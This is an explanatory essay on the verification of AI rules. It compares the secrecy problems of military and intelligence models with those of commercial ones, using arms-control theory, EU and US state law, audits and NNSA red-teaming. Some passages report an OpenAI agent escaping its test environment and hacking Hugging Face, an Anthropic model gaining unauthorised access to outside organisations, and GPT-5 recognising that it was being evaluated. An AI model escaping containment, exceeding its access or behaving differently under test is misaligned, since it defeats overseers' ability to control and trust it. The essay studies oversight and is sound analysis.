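# Why rules for military and intelligence AI are harder to verify than rules for commercial AI

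## Verification, secrecy and the tradeoff between them

Verification is the process of checking whether a party is complying with a rule, whether the parties agreed on the rule or a government imposed it. The party that must show its compliance is the prover, and the party that checks is the verifier, which may be a regulator, a private auditor, a rival state or an international body. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper on recording the data that enters and leaves AI computers, describes the verification of AI rules as a research agenda that emerged only recently, although several jurisdictions already have binding rules on the use, transparency and testing of AI systems.

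A hypothetical rule might bar anyone from deploying a model until it passes a set of questions testing whether it can help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. A retailer that wants to deploy a shopping assistant can give an inspector an account, let the inspector put thousands of questions to the model, and open the training records if doubts remain. The worst likely outcome is that a careless inspector leaks something useful to a competitor. If an intelligence agency wants to deploy a model that helps its analysts under the same rule, the inspector's questions may draw out the contents of secret reports, and an adversary who learns those contents may work out who supplied them.

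The CIA has already used AI to produce an intelligence report without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), and the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects "AI co-workers" in all of its analytic platforms within two years. Ellis said they would help with basic tasks but would not do the analysts' thinking for them, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

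How much secret information such a model can reveal depends on the stage at which the secrets were introduced. Training creates a model by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers, called weights, until the model captures the patterns in a body of data. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further, usually on less data, to shape the model's behaviour. Inference is running the model to do work, such as answering a question. An agency that buys a finished model and only runs it on secret documents has to protect the documents and the analysts' questions, but the weights contain none of the agency's secrets. If the agency trains or fine-tunes the model on those documents, traces of them end up in the weights, and the model itself becomes a secret. In March 2026 The Decoder reported that the US Department of War planned to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified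 data. Until then, models could process classified data but not be trained on it. Company staff would need a security clearance to get access.

The sensitivity of a case is the harm the prover would suffer if information exposed by verification reached the wrong hands. High sensitivity creates what arms control scholars call the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the prover must reveal enough to convince the verifier without endangering its own security.

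### Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control

The standard account of the tradeoff comes from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019). Arming is expensive, and two rivals could in principle agree to the outcome an arms race would produce and save the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because it doesn't explain why states so seldom prove their honesty by letting the other side inspect them.

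In the model, two states, A and B, bargain repeatedly over a disputed good. In each round, A either takes a costly action against B, such as an invasion or an arms build-up, or offers B a share of the good. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to invest in new weapons. An investment costs B k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A still detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B is open. Inspectors also see more than the forbidden weapons, so A may do better in a war or an arms race against an open B than against a closed one.

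A deal deters B from cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

S is the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both sides the cost of arming or fighting. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished, and δ, a number below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward B stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered, either because A detects the attempt or because the weapons appear. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating. For given stakes, the inequality sets a minimum value of τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. If A's spies and satellites can provide that much transparency on their own, the two states can make a "closed" deal, which has no inspectors.

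Where they fall short, B has to open up, but what A learns must not make attacking or out-arming B more attractive than keeping the bargain. This security requirement sets a maximum for τ, just as the transparency requirement sets a minimum. An "open" deal, one with inspections, exists only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

If openness revealed B's arming and nothing else, a deal would always be possible, however strong B's temptation to cheat and however slow A's response. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of any cheating at once and be no worse off militarily than without a deal, and both sides would have saved the expense of arming in the meantime. The obstacle in the theoretical model is therefore the other information that openness reveals, rather than distrust itself. This result assumes that enough access makes cheating visible. That is plausible for missiles and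 shipyards, but less obviously true of an AI model, which is a file that someone can copy.

Coe and Vaynman support the theory with cases from three periods. One is Iraq in the 1990s, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, with consequences that culminated in the 2003 invasion. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, and he slept in the presidential palaces, which were also possible hiding places for the programmes. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to organise his overthrow. An inspection thorough enough to clear Iraq would have shown his enemies how to reach him.

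Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A spy near a dockyard could see a battleship under construction, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Countries could quickly turn civilian aircraft factories and conscripts to military use, so limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors on site. Britain refused to accept them, partly because they would have discovered how low its stocks had run, which the First Lord of the Admiralty described as the "bareness of the cupboard".

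The Cold War is the closest thing to a test of this tradeoff, because the tradeoff changed while the rivals stayed the same. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks led to SALT I after satellites let each side see more for itself. In the first round of negotiations on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty used a narrower scheme with intrusive access to one production facility, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

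The arms races in these settings make up almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure includes all the spending in races where the tradeoff arose, whether or not the tradeoff caused it, and it depends on settings that Coe and Vaynman chose themselves. The evidence about motives is stronger, since much of it comes from internal documents in which officials weighed inspections in terms of this tradeoff.

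### What makes the tradeoff mild or severe

Coe and Vaynman argue that the severity of the tradeoff depends on what is being controlled and what secrets are close to it. Verifying a ban on producing fissile material requires visits to a few large plants, but verifying a ban on turning that material into warheads could require visits to many military bases, because the work is small in scale, quick and easy to pass off as conventional explosives testing. Inspections for the second ban would therefore expose far more of the inspected state's secrets for the same degree of assurance.

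*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines which AI treaties states could verify. Two of the three factors it identifies in this tradeoff are how sensitive the information is, for which it also uses the example of Saddam's security arrangements, and specificity, meaning how much a check reveals beyond compliance. Commercial secrets can block an agreement as well as military ones. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol. A main reason, according to the study, is that inspectors would have had to collect information on the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including trade secrets. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports that the United States rejected a proposed verification method for that treaty over concerns about proprietary information.

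The remaining factor is what the verifier can find out on its own. Good satellites may make inspectors unnecessary, as with SALT I. And if a rival's spies already know everything an inspection would accidentally reveal, admitting inspectors gives away nothing more. Neither satellites nor spies help the verifier much with AI. Outsiders can see data centres and power lines, but Harack and colleagues judge that even capable intelligence services are unlikely to get reliable, continuing access to the details of all the computations in a rival's data centres.

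### A toy calculation

Invented numbers can illustrate how the two requirements conflict. Suppose a prover gains g by cheating undetected and loses p, with no gain, if the verifier catches it. If the probability of detection is d, cheating yields (1 − d)g − dp on average. This is zero when d = g/(g + p), so deterrence requires a detection probability at least that high. If g is 4 and p is 1, the verifier must catch at least 80 per cent of violations.

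Suppose the agreement is worth 10 to the prover before inspection, and that inspections good enough to reach 80 per cent also reveal secrets. The retailer loses 1 from the leak, so the agreement is still worth 9 to it. The intelligence agency loses 15 and would be 5 better off refusing. A new inspection method that reached the same 80 per cent but reduced the agency's loss to 3 would leave it with a gain of 7, making the agreement possible again without any change in the rule or the agency's honesty.

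Sceptics of arms control would dispute the assumed penalty, p. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, complains in an occasional paper that Washington is typically reluctant to act on its opponents' violations and continues to observe agreements long after those opponents have stopped. In the toy example, a penalty of zero raises the required detection rate to 100 per cent. If the violator also keeps what it gained, no rate of detection deters it. Weak enforcement therefore limits what verification can do, but this applies to the retailer's regulator as much as to a treaty partner. The 10 is also an assumption. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) examines why adversaries do or do not negotiate, and puts other questions ahead of how to make an agreement enforceable.

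### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

These problems are worse for the weapons-knowledge test because it has to show that a model lacks an ability. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can prove its model has an ability by demonstrating it. Proving that a model lacks one is much harder, because when a model fails a test, the knowledge may be missing or the tester may have asked the wrong questions. The agency in the example also has to show that it isn't running another model that it never mentioned and nobody tested.

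History gives reason to worry about what provers leave out. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union ran a secret programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention until defectors exposed it, and that an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002. Neither programme was discovered through the relevant treaty's own procedures. Some scholars have concluded that inspectors in Iraq could never have proved that it had no banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman disagree, because the Iraq Survey Group did establish after the invasion that the weapons were gone. It did so at modest cost because it could go anywhere. On their view, absence can be proved, but only with a degree of access that Iraq's government could not have survived.

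Verifiers have ways to narrow the gap. They build agreements around declarations, because a list of sites or models contains specific claims they can check, and they use other means, such as intelligence, to look for omissions. They can also count a scarce input, such as AI chips. If a state owns 100,000 chips and can account for the work of 97,000, any hidden work has to run on the other 3,000. Harack and colleagues note that a secret chip factory would make the total wrong. For military systems, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for monitoring that can verify the absence of dangerous capabilities, and also for privacy-preserving agreements on what inspectors may examine. Both demands are reasonable, but the more thoroughly inspectors check for dangerous capabilities, the harder it becomes to protect other information.

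### Checking a secret without reading it

Two techniques could reduce how much secret information a check exposes without making the check less reliable. The older one is the cryptographic commitment. The agency runs the file containing its model through a mathematical function that returns a short string of characters, then hands over the string and keeps the model. In practice, nobody can reconstruct the file from the string or find a different file that produces the same string. If the agency later presents a model for testing, a computer can recompute the string and compare it with the original. The strings will match only if the agency has presented the model it committed to. Inspectors cannot tell from the string whether the model is safe or whether the agency has others.

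Confidential computing protects secrets during the test itself. Certain chips can seal off part of a machine so that a program can run on private data the machine's owner cannot read, and can issue a signed statement of which program ran. The agency supplies its model in encrypted form, the inspector supplies the secret questions, and both approve the testing program beforehand. The program releases only the score. Of the three factors, this improves specificity, because the model is as secret as before but the check now reveals almost nothing except whether the model passed.

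Some of Nvidia's AI chips already have such features, but how far to trust them depends on who is trying to defeat them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing AI chips may not withstand a well-resourced state. Harack and colleagues share this concern and propose a second route, in which inspected network equipment makes commitments about all the data passing through it and a neutral data centre runs the tests. They say the difficulty and cost of deploying this at scale are unknown. Ideally, a system would prove that the rules were followed and reveal nothing else. They expect no real system to achieve this, but they think serious work could bring one close within a few years.

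### Secret information and hostile verifiers

The retailer and the agency differ in how secret their information is and how hostile their verifier is. These two factors can vary separately, so describing the contrast as commercial against military conflates them.

The difficulty of inspecting an intelligence agency's model depends on who the inspector is. A cleared official of the same government may lawfully see classified material, so an inspection need not reveal it to anyone who isn't entitled to see it. The United States has bodies that could supply such officials. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, has a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing AI models. Using such an inspector raises ordinary questions about whether the inspector is competent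 and independent of the agency, and whether one more person should have access. An inspector sent by a rival state, however, represents the adversary from whom the agency is keeping the secret. Neither a clearance nor a promise of confidentiality solves that problem, so the inspection method must show the inspector almost nothing.

The secrecy risk of an inspection also depends on the inspector when the system is commercial. A domestic regulator has little use for the weights of a retailer's shopping assistant, but a foreign government might pass them to a competing firm in its own country.

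Verifiers also distrust provers, which makes verification harder even where no state secrets are involved. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) grade audits of AI companies into four levels according to how much the auditor takes on trust. The lowest level corresponds to the best of current practice. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but they consider the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Their suggestions for protecting the companies include showing some material only on site, to part of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Such agreements work between parties who can sue each other, so they would not protect a state's secrets from a foreign intelligence service.

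A friendly inspector therefore solves the agency's problem only if whoever needs convincing trusts that inspector's word. A parliament may accept a cleared official's report, but a rival government has no reason to. This is why *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* calls for verification by several parties instead of the self-verification on which current AI commitments rely. Coe and Vaynman consider a compromise in which a third party sees everything and reports only whether the prover complies. In principle this removes the tradeoff, but both sides must believe that the monitor is impartial and that nobody has infiltrated it. The UN inspectors in Iraq did not meet the second condition.

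Harack and colleagues place the systems that an AI treaty might regulate on a scale of sensitivity, which measures how secret the information involved is. They call commercial models trained on no particularly sensitive data "relatively benign" and the models that militaries and intelligence agencies create and use "maximally sensitive". They concentrate on the maximally sensitive models, which they expect to be much harder to verify because few methods can check them without revealing information unrelated to the agreement. They assume throughout that the verifier is another state or an international body, so the scale does not show how much easier it would be for an inspector from the same state to check a military model.

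## Commercial models under public law

The least sensitive case is a company that trains a general-purpose model mostly on data that is not secret and sells access to it, including to firms that build products on it. The company is the prover, and the verifier is either a public authority or an auditor the company hires because a law or a promise requires it. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have laws for developers of these models, although the EU law excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

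### What the European Commission may inspect

Under the EU's AI Act, developers disclose different amounts of information to different audiences (Margoni and King, 2026, *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*). A developer writes technical documentation for the authorities, gives other information to the firms that build on its model, adopts a copyright policy and publishes a summary of its training content. More sensitive material goes to fewer people, who must keep it confidential.

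Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. They must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harms. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among these harms.

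The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties and prefers to start with informal talks. If talks fail, it can demand documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The demand must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect or misleading answers (European Commission, *Article 91*). If the documents are insufficient, or if the office is investigating a large-scale risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so (European Commission, *Article 92*). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a third step, in which the office orders a developer to fix a problem or, at the extreme, to withdraw the model from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

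How much a test can reveal depends on the tester's access to the model. Most customers use a model through an API, an interface that takes in questions and returns answers. A tester with the same access learns how the model responds but little about why. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted in July, lets the Commission request access to the model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. The Commission's access may match that of the company's own employees if the aims of the test justify it.

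Access to the weights helps testers show that a model lacks a capability. When a model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and still refuse. A tester who holds the weights can retrain a copy until it stops refusing, then ask again. This doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing, but it removes refusal, a common cause of misleading results.

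The same regulation also protects the verifier's secrets. The Commission may require a company to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. A company that could read the test questions could train its next model to pass them. A few unlogged sessions are an inconvenience for a software firm, but an intelligence agency could hardly let outsiders work unrecorded on a machine that held its secrets.

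The Commission has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission sent the first formal information requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

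Two incidents over the summer were a harder test. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. According to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission was asking both companies for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter to EU leaders that month, urging the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

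Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. Constantin reports that some think its exemption for research also exempts the testing of models. If they are right, the Commission can demand the weights of a model on sale in Europe but has no authority over the experiments in which these agents escaped.

### What the American states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the main duties the three laws share are to publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A framework is the company's own account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. In Illinois it must also cover cybersecurity, internal governance and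 the risks of models that the company uses only internally, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The requirement on internal models covers some of the activity that the EU's research exemption may put outside the Commission's authority.

States set different deadlines for developers to report incidents. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers, lists 72 hours for New York and 15 days for California. A summary by Carahsoft, which supplies technology to governments, lists 72 hours for Illinois, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

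The larger difference is that only Illinois, of the three, requires an audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. From 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third-party auditor each year to check whether it is complying with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate for that purpose. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor must have technical expertise and follow generally accepted auditing standards.

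| Law | Published | Reported privately | What an outsider can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | Technical documentation; answers to formal requests; information for firms building on the model | The model, through an API or, if justified, with access to weights, code and infrastructure |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; transparency reports | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | No independent audit required |
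| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework; transparency reports | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | No independent audit required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework; transparency reports; a report of the audit | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Compliance and internal controls, each year from 2028 |

The EU and Illinois rows describe different checks. A European evaluator can query the model, while an Illinois auditor compares a company's conduct with the law and with the company's own framework. A company that faithfully follows a weak framework could therefore pass. The audit is more useful for catching a company that publishes a strong framework and then ignores it under commercial pressure, which outsiders would otherwise be unlikely to notice.

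The laws also draw on employees, who know what a company leaves out of its reports. Illinois requires an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee who raised the concern and quarterly summaries for directors. California also protects whistleblowers, but New York's act has no such provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The AI Office has set up its own confidential reporting tool. An engineer in Illinois can call the attorney general's hotline, whereas the defectors who exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme had to leave their country before they could report it.

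### The audits promised to the White House

No federal law in the United States requires audits of this kind, but six companies have promised them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The accord is two pages long, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it contains:

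- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to convene the board committee.

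A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The auditor has no deadline to finish, and the commitments don't specify what it may examine, what would count as a failure or who may read the findings. The auditor is also due a month before the minimum standards that it might be expected to audit against. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, which may close some of these gaps. The accord sets no legal penalty for missing a deadline. According to Mascellino, Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

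An earlier assessment shows some of what an outside evaluator can do by agreement with a company. In August 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. OpenAI gave METR access to the model in the weeks before release, let METR read the reasoning the model wrote before answering, and answered a list of questions about how it had developed the model. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, escaping and copying itself, or sabotaging its developers' work.

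METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this in the report. Some of the reassurance rested on OpenAI's answers, which METR could not independently check. On the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose for audits, this kind of assessment is near the end that relies more on trust. But it let an outsider see the model's written reasoning, which a test through the ordinary public service might not have done.

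### How companies keep their secrets

Even a company with no state secrets has strong reasons to protect its model weights, training methods and customer data. The weights matter most, because anyone who copies them has the finished product without paying to train it. A competitor could use the training methods to catch up. Customer data belongs partly to other people, and the company has usually promised to keep it private. Some of the Commission's current requests concern how companies monitor the use of their models, which is closely related to customer data.

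An API protects the first two fairly well, since the tester sees only answers. When a verifier needs to see more, the law has to provide the protection. *Article 78* of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only data strictly necessary for their task, must secure it against cyberattack, and must delete it once they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

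Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission examines the expert's security arrangements and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The company may object to the choice. Once appointed, the expert is bound by the same treaty article on professional secrecy as EU officials. The Commission can end the appointment if the expert's security measures prove inadequate.

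The most elaborate protections apply when the European Commission is preparing to fine a company. The accused company has a right to see the evidence against it, but the evidence may include the secrets of other firms, such as a competitor or a customer that complained. The Commission therefore gives the company copies with the secrets blacked out, and lets a small number of named lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the company read the full versions. In some cases they may do so only on the Commission's premises, and they may not tell their client what the secret passages contain. If one of them takes a job with the company, or with another firm in the same market, within three years of the investigation, they must inform the Commission and give assurances that they no longer have access to the material.

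Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can frustrate the Act's transparency duties by claiming trade secrecy for basic features of a system. In fining proceedings, the Commission can ask a company to justify each claim, document by document, and to describe in non-confidential terms what it has redacted. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not secret. It may also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest, after giving the owner a chance to object. California takes a lighter approach. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years. Capitol News Illinois reported that Illinois legislators added procedures for protecting proprietary information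 to the audit after hearing from Anthropic and others.

All of this depends on people whom a court can reach. The lawyer in the reading room is identifiable, has a career to lose and has signed an undertaking. If the lawyer leaks a training method, the owner can sue, and damages can make up for at least part of the loss. A lawsuit would not help a state whose secrets had reached a rival.

The AI Act also covers a more sensitive case. When police, immigration or asylum authorities develop certain high-risk AI systems themselves, the technical documentation stays on their premises, and only inspectors with a suitable security clearance may read it or a copy of it. This method is still legal and organisational, and it works because the inspectors and the authorities answer to the same state, or at least to states that recognise each other's clearances.

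Domestic law also has the advantage that the authorities can choose the penalty. In the toy calculation earlier, cheating stops being profitable when the chance of detection reaches g/(g + p), where g is the gain from cheating and p the penalty. Suppose a company stands to gain 1 billion by breaking a rule. Christoph calculates that 3 per cent of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. With a penalty of 9 billion, a detection rate of 10 per cent is enough, so the verifier can look less closely and learn fewer secrets. In Illinois the maximum penalty is $3 million per violation, according to Capitol News Illinois. For a single violation, that raises the required rate to 99.7 per cent. Real companies also fear lawsuits and lost customers, and regulators rarely impose the maximum. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the Illinois audit will have to rely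 heavily on publicity.

Verifiers of commercial AI may not be entirely harmless, and a leak may do more than cost the company money. The European Commission, a foreign authority to OpenAI and Anthropic, can now ask for the weights of their best models. The companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's Court of Justice, whereas a state has far less recourse against a hostile inspector. According to the November open letter, the latest models have also acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities. If so, a thief who stole the weights could hurt many people besides the company's shareholders. A commercial model can thus become a security matter because of what it can do, even if none of its training data was secret.

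### Where the checks are weak

So far, the EU has mostly used its powers to ask questions, though they look strong on paper. The open letter objects that the most demanding duties still rely on what developers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. That work requires qualified staff, and the right to inspect weights is of little use without them. Christoph found in May that the unit overseeing the most advanced models was small and that few independent evaluators were qualified to assess them. He cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the letter, that the AI Office should have at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

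In the United States, the company picks its auditor under both the Illinois law and the White House accord. An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings, especially when a handful of developers make up the whole market. To address this, the Illinois law requires screening for conflicts of interest and a published report. The accord specifies an "independent" auditor, but the published commitments include no test of independence. In the EU, the Commission appoints the experts, so their next contract doesn't depend on pleasing the company they are evaluating. Their past work may still create conflicts of interest, since most people with the right skills have worked for or with AI developers, and a review of the previous 12 months won't reveal older ties.

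Even with an honest auditor and a cooperative company, testing would remain technically difficult because some models can recognise a test. METR found passages in GPT-5's written reasoning in which the model correctly identified that it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it detects a test than it does in ordinary use, its results will be too good, and more questions of the same kind won't correct them. Testers can make their questions resemble real work and compare the results with records of how the model behaves for customers, although those records are private. They can also look inside the model for signs that it is treating the test differently, which is one use for the right to inspect a running system. It is uncertain how well these methods will work on newer models. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming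 technically harder to monitor.

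## Commercial models tested with classified knowledge

When a regulator inspects a commercial model, most of the secrets at risk belong to the company, but testing whether a chatbot can help someone build a nuclear weapon also puts the government's secrets at risk. The tester needs questions that a weapons designer would consider important, and correct answers to compare with the chatbot's replies. Publishing those answers would give readers the information that the test is meant to keep from them.

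A company would struggle to write such a test alone, and might break the law if it succeeded. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even if that person has never seen a classified document. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* examines whether the doctrine could apply to AI, and suggests that if a developer can stop a model from communicating nuclear secrets, perhaps only the model's outputs are born secret, not the model itself. Developers can filter the outputs of a model they run on their own servers, but they have little ability to do so once anyone can download the model's weights.

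### The classified red-teaming

In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear stockpile, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, or attacking it to find its weaknesses. Government specialists working in a top secret environment tried to get Claude to give answers that would help with a weapon. Anthropic believed that no frontier model had been in such an environment before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

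Testing Claude where the secrets were kept suited both Anthropic and the NNSA. Anthropic risked little by letting its own government run a copy of the model, whereas the NNSA would have exposed its questions by sending them to Anthropic. But the public learned only that the test had taken place. Anthropic withheld the findings because they were sensitive, though it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations that could run their own tests.

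### A classifier built from a shareable list

After a year of red-teaming, Anthropic and the NNSA began building a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, to catch dangerous conversations as they happened. According to a 2025 Anthropic post, the NNSA used its red-teaming to write a list of signs that separate possible weapons work from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of security classification that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, and they used it to build the classifier.

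Testing the classifier was harder because the NNSA couldn't release classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, some harmful and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 of these artificial prompts. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the right labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

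The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that it labelled the other 5.2 per cent of harmful prompts as harmless.

All the errors came from harmful prompts. The classifier missed 5.2 per cent of these and had an overall error rate of 3.8 per cent, so about 73 per cent of the prompts must have been harmful. In a set of 300, roughly 220 would be harmful, of which the classifier missed 11, and only 80 would be benign. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of benign conversations would still have a 45 per cent chance of classifying all 80 correctly. Harmful conversations are rare in real use, and if one nuclear conversation in 1,000 were harmful, that classifier would raise about ten false alarms for every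 correct one.

The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had prompted many people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. Another tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as talk about the news. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This was a useful blind trial, but their prompts were deliberately alarming, and someone with a real weapons programme would presumably be more careful.

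Because the NNSA's guidance shaped both the classifier and its test, a high score shows mainly that the classifier follows the guidance. If the guidance omitted a route to a weapon, the test would probably omit it too. The NNSA may have had to leave out some warning signs because they could reveal too much to people without clearances.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, has a more basic objection. She calls Anthropic's promise "security theater" and argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot. But a model may not need secrets to help someone design a weapon. Princeton CITP points to John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate who in 1976 showed how easily someone could design a nuclear weapon on paper from public information alone. The NNSA's red-teaming presumably produced some of the best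 evidence on whether Claude can do anything comparable, but neither Khlaaf nor Anthropic's defenders can cite it in public.

### Government testing since then

Two government bodies test commercial models more broadly: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary work with both, which began as consultations and grew into continuing access to Anthropic's systems at several stages of development. Early access lets a company fix problems before customers have the model. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST announced a platform that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data.

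The National Security Agency (NSA) now has a larger role in this testing than either institute. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register, calls for a classified benchmarking process, a standard set of tests for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August as the deadline for this process. The government then asks developers of covered models for up to 30 days of early access. They can refuse, but Breaking Defense (2026) points out that they cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight.

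The agency's influence may go further than the order suggests. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. VandeHei compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. In those cases, the public doesn't learn even the outcome of the review.

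### How to check a secret test

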